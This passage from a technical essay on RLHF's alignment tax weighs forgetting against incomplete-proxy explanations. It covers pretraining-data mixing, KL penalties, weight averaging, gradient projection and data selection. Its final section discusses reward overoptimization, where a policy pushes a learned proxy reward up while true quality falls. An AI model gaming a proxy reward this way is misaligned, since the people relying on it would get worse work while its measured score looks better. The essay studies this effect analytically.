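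But a correlation with KL divergence cannot show what caused the model to change. A reward that omits translation might push a model far from its starting point, and KL divergence would then predict the loss in translation even though the reward caused it. Comparing models with equal KL divergence would hide this effect, because the reward acts through that divergence. Supporters of the incomplete-proxy explanation can therefore accept every correlation in these studies and argue that stronger optimization of a learned reward moves a model further from its starting point.

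The place where researchers measure KL divergence matters as well. Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on prompts from the new task, whereas *RL Forgets!* argues that forgetting depends on how much the model changes on the old ones. *TMS* (2026) gives a limit that applies to the test prompts themselves. If scores run from 0 to 1, then

change in average score ≤ average of √(2 × KL divergence)

A KL divergence of 0.02 on every translation prompt would limit the change in score to 0.2, or 20 points on a 100-point scale. The limit applies equally to gains and losses, so a large KL divergence is also compatible with a large improvement. A single KL figure for a whole training run cannot explain why InstructGPT got better at RTE and worse at translation.

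These comparisons also did not vary what the reward left out. Neither the reward in the reinforcement learning runs nor the training examples in the SFT runs covered the unrelated benchmarks. The omitted abilities often survived, which is evidence against the idea that omission alone destroys them. But the results do not show whether InstructGPT would have kept its French translation ability if contractors had ranked translations, so the neglect form of the incomplete-proxy explanation remains open.

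## What mixing in pretraining data and penalizing change show

OpenAI tried two remedies for InstructGPT's benchmark regressions. It mixed pretraining text into reinforcement learning, and it strengthened the penalty on KL divergence from the model's starting point. Adding the text recovered much of the lost performance, but strengthening the penalty did not, which is puzzling if KL divergence predicts forgetting. OpenAI did not test whether ranking translations would have prevented the decline in French translation.

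### The three terms of the objective

For PPO-ptx, Ouyang and colleagues maximized

average of [ reward(x, y) − β · log( p_new(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ · average of log p_new(z)

The first average covers the training prompts x and the model's own answers y. The second covers passages z, which OpenAI picked at random from GPT-3's pretraining data.

The first term is the reward model's score and the second is the KL penalty, as in ordinary PPO. The third is the log-probability of the pretraining text, the same quantity that GPT-3's original training maximized. If a passage contains French, the third term falls whenever the model gets worse at predicting the French words. Computing this term requires neither generated text nor the reward model.

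OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. Rewards and log-probabilities have different units, so a γ of 27.8 does not mean that pretraining text counted 28 times as much as reward. Training included eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote, or about 2 million passages in a standard run of 256,000 answers.

### How much each remedy recovered

Ouyang and colleagues chose γ by training 1.3-billion-parameter models with different values and testing them on DROP and SQuADv2. With γ at 20 or more, both scores recovered. Larger values lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but contractors' quality ratings hardly changed. The researchers judged that 27.8 worked well at every size from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

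They then removed the pretraining text and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. The two scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. In theory, if one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, optimization multiplies its relative probability by e^(1/β). At the default β, that factor is e^50, so the higher-reward answer gets practically all the probability. At 2.0, it is only about 1.6. Even with the reward's influence this weak, the model was worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension.

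The recovery from mixing depended heavily on the prompt. This table shows how much of PPO's loss relative to GPT-3 disappeared in the finished PPO-ptx models:

| Test | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 1% | none | 78% |
| | few-shot | 95% | all | all |
| DROP | zero-shot | none | none | 15% |
| | few-shot | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| French to English | zero-shot | 55% | 53% | 69% |
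| | few-shot | 62% | 65% | 76% |
| HellaSwag | both | all | all | all |

Mixing in pretraining data essentially did not improve reading comprehension in the two smaller models when the prompt had no solved examples. Predicting web pages trains a model to continue patterns in a document, including a series of solved examples in a prompt. Mixing may therefore have restored the tendency to copy the examples' format as much as the ability to read.

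Translation is better evidence that mixing in pretraining data restores an ability, because translation scores improved by similar amounts with both kinds of prompt. OpenAI also tuned γ only on DROP and SQuADv2, so the gains on translation and HellaSwag cannot be explained by tuning γ to those benchmarks.

Some of the loss remained even in the largest model. In zero-shot tests, the 175B PPO-ptx model scored between 4 and 5 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and translation, and 12 points below it on DROP.

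Longer training removed some of the benefit of mixing in pretraining data. When OpenAI trained the 1.3B PPO-ptx model for twice as long, to 512,000 answers with three random seeds, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. The high starting scores suggest that, at this size, the brief supervised stage before reinforcement learning had not harmed reading comprehension. The decline came during reinforcement learning, despite the mixing.

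The longer run used proportionally more pretraining text, so a smaller share of that text does not explain the decline. In Palit and colleagues' simple model of forgetting, slow erosion also continued despite rehearsal. The trade-off form of the incomplete-proxy explanation also allows for a slow decline. A fixed γ penalizes the loss of an ability, but optimization can still erode that ability if the reward gained outweighs the penalty.

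### Why the KL penalty failed

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicted forgetting even though they measured the divergence on prompts from the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this result surprising. But the correlation compares runs that reached different solutions, some much closer to the starting model than others. A penalty can stop a run short without leading it to a better solution.

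The effect of a penalty also depends on which prompts it covers. Phan and colleagues point out that a penalty computed on the current task does not guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge. InstructGPT's penalty covered only the training prompts.

In the two-weight example of interference, training only on the new input (1, 0), whose correct answer is 0, eventually lowers the first weight from 1 to 0. As a result, the answer to the old input (1, 1) falls from 2, which is correct, to 1.

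Suppose training also penalizes changes in the answer to the new input, as InstructGPT's penalty did. If the penalty counts as much as the new task, the first weight stops at 0.5. The old answer is then 1.5, and the new answer is wrong by 0.5. A stronger penalty protects the old answer more but makes the new one worse by the same amount. The second weight never moves, because the new input doesn't use it.

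If training also includes the old input, the weights can settle at 0 and 2, which makes both answers correct. Penalizing changes in the old answer leads to the same solution. In this example, the result depends on which inputs the extra term covers, not on whether that term is a penalty or more training data.

The two remedies are also mathematically similar. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that training a model to predict a fixed body of text minimizes the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's, plus a constant. The third term of PPO-ptx is therefore a kind of KL penalty, computed on web text.

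It also measures the divergence in the opposite direction. PPO's usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, so it gives little weight to good answers that the model has stopped producing. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers. If a model that wrote two frog stories equally often now writes one of them 99.9% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.69, close to its maximum, while the forward KL is 2.8 and would keep growing without limit as the other story became rarer.

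*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both directions on the old task's prompts. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on math and then on general chat, with a learned reward model scoring the chat answers. In the table, "math loss prevented" is relative to chat training without a penalty, and "chat gain kept" is the share of the reward gain from that training that remained with the penalty.

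| Model | Reverse KL: math loss prevented | Reverse KL: chat gain kept | Forward KL: math loss prevented | Forward KL: chat gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68% | 85% | 71% | 93% |
| 1.7B | 26% | 102% | 73% | 98% |
| 4B | none (much larger loss) | 78% | 45% | 102% |

A forward KL penalty on mathematics prompts prevented 45% to 73% of the loss and reduced chat reward little or not at all. A reverse KL penalty was unreliable even on the right prompts. InstructGPT's penalty may therefore have failed because it used both the wrong prompts and the wrong KL direction.

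Another possible reason is that a stronger penalty does not reduce the number of weight updates. A standard InstructGPT run made about 4,000 updates, and Luo and colleagues found that noise in updates can gradually erode a model's understanding. OpenAI ruled out the choice of reference model as an explanation, since measuring the penalty from GPT-3 or from PPO's starting model gave similar results.

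Song and colleagues repeated the comparison between mixing and penalties with a newer 0.76-billion-parameter model, which they trained on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. In some runs, general text made up 0.2% to 5% of the training tokens. Other runs used one of three KL penalties on the mathematics prompts. Every run with mixed-in text scored higher than every run with a penalty on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The strongest penalty also cut mathematics accuracy substantially.

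### What the repair proves

Both explanations predict that mixing would work, so its success doesn't show that the regressions were only forgetting. Web text includes French and many passages that require reading comprehension, so by mixing it in, OpenAI was adding some of the missing abilities to the objective. Based on their theory, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this step. Researchers who study forgetting also recommend it, under the name "replay", which means continuing to train on old material.

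Only the trade-off form predicts that restoring translation will lower the reward much, so the drop in reward is more informative than the recovery itself. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but only slightly at the values that worked. Contractors liked PPO-ptx about as much as PPO, though it did slightly worse at larger model sizes on prompts written for GPT-3. Mixing therefore recovered more than half of the translation loss with almost no drop in human preference. This counts against a forced trade-off for the part that recovered, but recovering the rest might have lowered reward or preference more.

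HellaSwag also counts against a forced trade-off, since PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on it at all three sizes while producing answers that contractors preferred.

But the extra pretraining text may have caused the HellaSwag gain. A fairer comparison would train GPT-3 on the same 2 million passages without any reward, and that model might score even higher. Mixing can teach a model new things as well as preserve what it already learned. In Song and colleagues' experiment, mixing in 2% general text raised accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 51% before reinforcement learning to 67%.

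TruthfulQA is the clearest case of a cost. These are the shares of answers that were both true and informative:

| Size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 19% | 52% | 29% |
| 6B | 19% | 57% | 46% |
| 175B | 25% | 75% | 69% |

Mixing erased almost three quarters of PPO's gain in the smallest model and about an eighth in the largest. This would fit the trade-off form if the smallest model lacked room for both truthfulness and its older abilities. But web text also contains the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, so training on it could teach the model those misconceptions again. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing may encourage undesirable behavior found in the pretraining data. If mixing does reteach misconceptions, the two parts of the objective would conflict directly at any model size.

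Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested directly whether limited capacity forces a trade-off between learning new skills and keeping old ones. They fine-tuned very small models on Spanish while penalizing changes on text the models had generated themselves. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

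Capacity is the kind of scarce resource that the trade-off form needs, but it was scarce only in a model that had used nearly all of it. OpenAI pretrained the 175B GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, so a lack of capacity probably did not cause its benchmark regressions. The trade-off could occur in some newer small models, which developers pretrain on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues did not use a reward, so their result is about capacity, not the pressure a reward creates.

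### Replay and data selection since 2025

Phan and colleagues note that many recent methods for training reasoning models weaken or drop the KL penalty to encourage exploration. Their method, RECAP, uses replay to protect other abilities. It adds general tasks to reinforcement learning and keeps adjusting the weight of each objective, giving more to those that are still improving or fluctuating and less to those that have leveled off. With RECAP, their model finished about 2% above where it started on a perception task that had suffered under training on reasoning alone. Some of the added tasks have their own rewards, such as one for locating objects in an image accurately, so RECAP works partly by making the reward more complete.

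Replay can also help with abilities that the replayed material does not cover. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) trained a student model to match a teacher that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. It also trained the student to match the original base model on some additional coding prompts. This improved five of eight scores outside the main task and lowered the main mathematics test score by 0.18 points. One of the five improved scores was on a mathematics competition, which rose by 6.67 points even though the added prompts were about code. Forgetting explains this more easily than the idea that an objective protects only the abilities it includes.

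Adding relevant text can also lower accuracy. In Song and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised accuracy on MBPP+, a programming test, from 21% to 25%. With 2% general text mixed in, accuracy was only 19%, although about a quarter of that text came from code sources. In a test with a 0.5% mix, removing the code sources improved programming accuracy, as did ending the mixing halfway through training.

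Marek and colleagues found that replay can also fail when the model's original pretraining data is unavailable. They fine-tuned a Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Because they didn't have Llama's pretraining data, they also trained it to predict text from another model's pretraining data, which made the forgetting worse. A forward KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting, probably because the penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions, not to learn unfamiliar text.

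Kim and colleagues reduced forgetting without adding any general data to the training objective. Their method, BALIGN, gives each preference pair a risk score and trains only on the safest pairs. The score combines the probability gap and vocabulary similarity from their sorting experiments with the difference in length between the two answers. Training on the fifth of the pairs with the smallest length differences lowered general test scores by 0.38 points, compared with 2.19 for the fifth with the largest. Accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose by about 3 points in both cases.

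They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on preferences about harmlessness:

| Training data | Loss on general tests | Gain in preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| Safest 5% by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data, since a random 5% reduced it almost as much as the selected 5%. Selection mainly improved what the model learned about preferences. The selected pairs produced a larger gain than the full dataset with about a sixth of the loss, so most of the full dataset's loss was unnecessary for the gain.

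This is evidence that a repair can work without adding the missing abilities to the objective. The random 5% left the mix of preferences essentially unchanged and still avoided four fifths of the loss, so a change in the proxy does not explain that result. Supporters of the incomplete-proxy explanation can reply that other kinds of selection do change the proxy. Removing pairs with large length differences, for instance, gives the model less reason to treat length as a sign of quality.

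## What weight averaging and projected updates show

Weight averaging repairs a model after training has finished, without changing the reward or adding any data. Each weight in the repaired model lies between its values before and after RLHF:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before RLHF + α × weights after RLHF

If training moved a weight from 0.10 to 0.30 and α is 0.5, the averaged model uses 0.20. Averaging doesn't require anyone to specify which abilities to protect, so any recovery cannot come from adding the missing abilities to the reward.

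### Averaging compared with other repairs

Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging with the main alternatives on OpenLLaMA-3B. Their pre-RLHF model had already been fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations, so averaging could not restore anything lost during that fine-tuning.

| Repair | How it limits the loss |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses the model from round 2, 4, 6 or 8 instead of round 10 |
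| Weight penalties | Make training pay for moving the weights |
| LoRA | Freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones |
| Distillation | Makes training pay when outputs differ from the starting model's |
| KL penalty | Subtracts from the reward as answer probabilities change (PPO only) |
| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into the training data |

Each repair was tested at several strengths, and reward was plotted against benchmark scores. The repairs reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. At a given reward, weight averaging kept benchmark scores higher than nearly all the other repairs did.

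The advantage is easier to trust on translation and reading comprehension than on common sense. Across the repairs that used no pretraining text, translation scores ranged over about 25 BLEU points and reading comprehension scores over about 7 F1 points. Common-sense accuracy varied by only about 1.5 points, so its ranking depends on fractions of a point.

The setup may also have favored averaging over repairs applied during rejection sampling. To test those repairs, Lin and colleagues saved the best answers from an ordinary run, then trained the starting model on that fixed set with the repair in place. Chen and colleagues found that models forget more when they train on a fixed set of their own answers than when they keep generating new ones. This problem does not affect the comparison between averaging and early stopping, which matters most here, because early stopping used models from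 the ordinary run.

The KL penalty did poorly, as it had at OpenAI. Stronger penalties protected reading comprehension somewhat, but averaging the PPO model's weights gave a much better combination of reward and reading scores. Lin and colleagues tried only three penalty strengths, from 0.05 to 0.2, partly because PPO collapsed under weaker penalties before reaching its best reward.

Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost on translation and common sense. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample, which they put at roughly 400 million tokens, or about 0.03% of OpenLLaMA's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Their implementation notes instead give 400 million as the size of the alignment data, which would make the largest replay set 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13%. Either way, a random sample contains little of any rare kind of text. If one pretraining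 token in a thousand were French, a sample of 400 million would include only about 400,000 French tokens.

If the incomplete-proxy explanation is right, the natural way to protect translation is to add it to the objective. Yet weight averaging protected translation better than replay did, without adding anything to the objective. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the replayed text may have contained very little French, in which case replay hardly added translation to the objective either.

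### The lowest layers

OpenLLaMA-3B processes text through 26 layers in sequence. Lin and colleagues divided these into a lower block (layers 1 to 8), a middle block (9 to 17) and an upper block (18 to 26). They averaged the weights of one block at a time and kept the RLHF weights in the other two.

Averaging the lower block raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, and the same happened in models trained with DPO and PPO. Some of RLHF's changes to the lowest layers had therefore hurt both reading comprehension and reward. A forced trade-off cannot explain that damage, because undoing it did not lower the reward. The damage also resembles what Zheng and colleagues found in their experiment with invented biographies, where freezing the lowest layers preserved much of the old knowledge.

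Lin and colleagues explain the gain by feature diversity. In their theory, each of two models performs its task using n weak clues, any of which can fail with probability p, and the models have n_o clues in common. A single model's accuracy increases with (1 − p)√n. If the two tasks are similar, the averaged model can use both sets of clues, and its accuracy increases with

√2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n_o)

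The averaged model is as accurate as a single model with 2n²/(n + n_o) clues, where n is the number of clues each model has and n_o is the number they share. If two models have 20 clues each and share none, their average performs like a model with 40. If they share 10, it performs like a model with about 27, and if they share all 20, averaging gains nothing. Averaging also gains nothing if the tasks are unrelated. Lower layers represent basic features, such as what words mean, which chatting and reading both need. The theory therefore predicts the largest gains from averaging those layers.

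The theory applies only loosely to RLHF. Lin and colleagues derived it for simple one-layer classifiers. RLHF also starts from the same model that averaging later mixes back in, so the two models probably share most of their clues, which would make the predicted gain small. The theory also does not explain why heavier averaging lowers the reward, because it predicts that averaging models for unrelated tasks does not reduce performance on either task.

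### Different ratios for different layers

Since the blocks responded differently, Lin and colleagues developed heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each block its own ratio. It works as follows:

1. Train the model with RLHF as usual.
2. Generate answers to the training prompts with the trained model, and sample about 2,000 from the 5,000 with the highest reward.
3. Divide the layers into three blocks, each with its own α, and fix the average of the three ratios.
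4. Adjust the ratios so that the merged model gives the saved answers the highest possible probability.

The last step replaces direct optimization of the reward, which would require another round of reinforcement learning. It sets only three numbers, so it can't overfit much.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to two chat models with 7 billion parameters. Win rate here is how often GPT-4 judged a model's answers better than GPT-4's own.

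| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, so these models had been losing some ability without any gain in preference. But the improvements are small, at most 1.5 points. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training, so it does not show how much of the lost ability averaging recovered.

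For these tests, Lin and colleagues used their recommended α of 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment. The resulting mixture is almost certainly 80% RLHF model and 20% starting model, so it undoes a fifth of the change RLHF made to the weights. Their printed formula gives the reverse proportions, but these seem inconsistent with their comparison of repairs on OpenLLaMA. Rewards there ran from about 5 to about 7, and mixtures with a base α between 0.2 and 0.4 scored roughly 6.6 to 7.0, which is implausibly high for models made mostly of the starting weights.

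At the same average ratio, dividing the network into nine blocks instead of three made the method slightly worse. The reward rose, but reading comprehension fell. Lin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The trade-off form of the incomplete-proxy explanation also predicts this result, since the extra freedom to pursue reward reduced an ability that the reward doesn't measure.

Tuning the averaging ratios on a benchmark had a similar drawback. Lin and colleagues also used an earlier method, AdaMerging, to set a separate ratio for each of the 26 layers from labeled reading-comprehension questions. The resulting model did poorly on common sense, so the benchmark was an incomplete proxy for the abilities they wanted to keep.

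### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Averaging acts after the damage. Sun and colleagues try to prevent it by changing each training step, using a method called orthogonal gradient projection. If g is the update that safety training asks for, and u is a direction of length 1 that affects a general ability, the model instead takes the update

g − (g · u) u

The subtracted term is the part of g that lies along u. The rest of g should leave the general ability unchanged, at least for a small step.

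The two-weight example of interference shows why this can work. Ordinary training lowers only the first weight, in the direction (−1, 0), and the old answer drops from 2 to 1. The old answer is the sum of the weights, so only movement along (1, 1) changes it. Removing that part of (−1, 0) leaves (−½, ½), which lowers the first weight and raises the second by the same amount. Training then reaches weights of 0 and 2, where both answers are correct.

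A language model has no single direction for each ability, so Sun and colleagues estimated one direction for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each from a small set of examples. They recalculated both every few steps because the directions change as the model changes. When they calculated the directions only once, at the start of DPO, the model scored no better on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, than it did without projection.

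The experiments used two chat models, trained on 10,000 safety examples first with SFT and then with DPO. They compared projected updates with weight averaging and with mixing in 10,000 general examples. IFEval tests instruction-following, AdvGLUE tests robustness to altered inputs, and MMLU tests knowledge. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety. Higher scores are better on all five.

| Model | Test | Before | Safety training | With averaging | With general data | With projection |
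|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| | AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.3 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 70.6 |
| | StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| | WildChat | 16.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 59.2 | 57.7 |
| | AdvGLUE | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 43.7 |
| | MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
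| | StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 83.3 | 75.7 | 94.5 |
| | WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 36.0 | 17.6 | 45.8 |

On Qwen, projection prevented 97% of the loss in instruction-following and kept almost all of the safety gain. Qwen could evidently become much safer without getting worse at following instructions. Projection did less well on Llama, where it prevented 60% of the loss and lost almost a third of the safety gain on WildChat. Projection also left Qwen's MMLU score slightly lower than ordinary safety training did.

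Averaging had a much larger downside here than in Lin and colleagues' experiments. It recovered 69% of Qwen's loss in instruction-following and 78% of Llama's, but erased about 40% of the safety gain on StrongReject in both models.

Sun and colleagues report an average gain over the original chat model, which projection raised from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure averages the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low original score can dominate it. Qwen scored 0.5 on SimpleQA after ordinary safety training and 3.0 with projection. That 2.5-point difference accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 percentage points that projection added to Qwen's average gain, so the scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence.

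Projection also depends on which abilities are chosen for protection. In an experiment with DPO alone, projecting with only the truthfulness examples raised Qwen's SimpleQA score from 1.6 to 3.2 but lowered its IFEval score from 63.2 to 61.7. Adding the helpfulness examples brought IFEval back to 63.4. Although projection doesn't change the training objective, the reference examples specify additional abilities to preserve. Its success is therefore as compatible with the neglect form of the incomplete-proxy explanation as with forgetting. Averaging is a cleaner test because it doesn't require choosing which abilities to protect.

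### Why averaging can beat early stopping

One objection to averaging is that it undoes some of the damage only because it undoes some of the optimization. If so, stopping training early would work just as well, and in the two-weight example it gives the same result. Ordinary training moves the first weight in a straight line from 1 to 0. Averaging the start and end equally gives 0.5, which is also the weight's value halfway through training, and the old answer is 1.5 in both cases.

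Real training does not follow a straight line, and averaging could do better partly because the updates vary randomly. Luo and colleagues found that noise in the updates gradually eroded a model's understanding. Suppose each of 100 steps moves the weights one unit in the same reward-raising direction and one unit in a new random direction. The useful moves add up to 100 units, but the random ones partly cancel and typically total √100, or 10.

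Stopping after 50 steps gives 50 units of useful movement and about 7 of random movement. Averaging the starting and final weights equally gives the same 50 useful units but only 5 random ones. If the damage grows with the square of the random movement, averaging does half as much damage as stopping early for the same progress toward reward.

This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that noise caused OpenLLaMA's losses. *Rewarded soups* (2023) averages models trained on different rewards, and the averaged models sometimes beat models trained directly on a combination of rewards. The paper speculates that this may be because averaging reduces variance.

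At the same reward, the averaged model kept more of its other abilities than the early-stopped model. Whatever the mechanism, this shows that some of OpenLLaMA's loss of ability was not necessary to reach that reward. With an efficient optimizer, the neglect form allows such loss, but the trade-off form does not.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also suggests that ordinary RLHF changes a model more than necessary. Its method penalizes distance from a blend of the current and starting models, and the paper reports higher reward for less KL divergence on three datasets. But the divergence plotted for this method is measured from the blend, so it is not fully comparable with the divergence plotted for other methods.

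The rest of the loss may still have been necessary to gain reward. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, light averaging did not lower the reward, but heavier averaging did. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* likewise found that mixing SFT and RLHF weights reduced the benchmark loss but lowered the reward. Its method merges at every training step instead of once at the end, and the paper reports higher rewards with a smaller benchmark loss. A loss that occurs with one method may therefore be avoidable with another, so the slope of the averaging curve gives only an upper limit on how much of the loss was necessary.

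### Whether averaging has largely fixed the losses

Lin and colleagues write that their best method significantly reduces the alignment tax but does not eliminate it. They leave open how small the tax could become.

Some newer results are more favorable. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged pretrained models with their finished chat versions, so the averaging covers all of the training after pretraining. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5% before that training and 29.1% after it. A blend that gave the chat model 70% of the weight scored 33.0%, better than either. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost 2.6 points after the same stage of training, and the best blend scored more than 4 points above the chat model.

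Those blends also restored some of the models' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy. But the best blend for MMLU-Pro was close to half pretrained model, and Hu and colleagues found that instruction-following weakened and toxicity increased as the pretrained model's share grew. Blending therefore fully restored accuracy on these tests but undid part of what the later training was meant to achieve.

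Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that averaging does not reliably reduce forgetting. They compared models question by question, because an average score can hide losses that new correct answers offset. They then merged three 7-billion-parameter models with their earlier versions:

- **Qwen2.5-Coder:** even a small share of the earlier model's weights made performance worse.
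- **OpenThinker3:** a small share made performance much worse.
- **OpenThinker:** merging gave small overall gains, but the merged model also got a moderate number of questions wrong that the unmerged one had answered correctly.

Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons. They merged only two models at a time, whereas successful studies often merge eight or more, and their models' weights may have moved unusually far during training. The first reason cannot be the whole explanation, since Lin and colleagues also merged only two. The second is more plausible. The midpoint between two distant sets of weights may not be a working model, but RLHF usually changes the weights less than teaching a model to code does.

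In all three cases, merging partly undid a stage of training other than RLHF. Qwen2.5-Coder had been further pretrained on code, and the OpenThinker models had been trained to imitate worked reasoning. The failures of merging in these cases are therefore little evidence of how well averaging repairs losses from RLHF. But they show that averaging can fail to repair losses that no reward caused, so a loss that remains after averaging is not a sign that optimizing a proxy produced it.

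Weight averaging largely fixed the accuracy loss in some newer chat models, but in Sun and colleagues' experiments it also gave up about two fifths of the safety gain on StrongReject, and for OpenLLaMA an alignment tax remained even with the best method. "Largely fixed" is therefore too strong as a general description. Averaging is better described as recovering, with little compute, the part of the loss that did not increase reward, and the size of this part varies from one model to another.

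## How the regressions differ from overoptimization of the reward

Overoptimization is the clearest measured case of Goodhart's law in RLHF, and it makes the model worse at the task being rewarded. If a model is rewarded for writing stories about frogs, for example, the reward model's score keeps rising as training continues while the stories get worse. InstructGPT's largest benchmark regressions were in translation and reading comprehension, which its reward model had rarely or never learned to judge. Evidence that optimization degrades a rewarded task is therefore not necessarily evidence about these regressions.

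### A stronger judge in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward, a stronger reward model that stood in for the true objective. Their gold reward was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they used to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy.

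They optimized the proxy reward with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Under both methods, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so the model cannot forget anything, and the fall in gold reward in that case must come from selecting on the proxy.

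Gao and colleagues found a formula for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the gold reward starts at zero, then

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and Gao and colleagues used this upper bound as its value.

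Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show the shape of the curve:

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing among 147 stories gives the best result, but with 24 million to choose from, the selected story is on average no better than one picked at random, even though proxy scores keep rising. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

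The logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula delays the decline. With the same α and β, the peak would come at a d of about 20, or a KL divergence of about 400. The fitted coefficients differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning did use far more KL divergence for the same effect. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike.

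### What changed the curve

Adding a KL penalty to PPO acted like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the penalized models had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

This penalty probably failed for a different reason than InstructGPT's did. InstructGPT's penalty did not cover the reading tests, while this one covered the same kind of prompt on which quality fell.

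The size of the language model made little difference to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter model and a 6-billion-parameter model against the same proxy. The gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same for both, and the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimize faster.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did find an effect of model size. A model with 1 billion parameters began to overoptimize almost immediately, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone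 to it. It is reassuring that neither study found that a larger model exploited its proxy more, but both used models that are now small and old.

Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Above that number, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. The benefit came from new comparisons rather than longer training, since four passes over the same data made no difference.

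Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√ min(log M, K)

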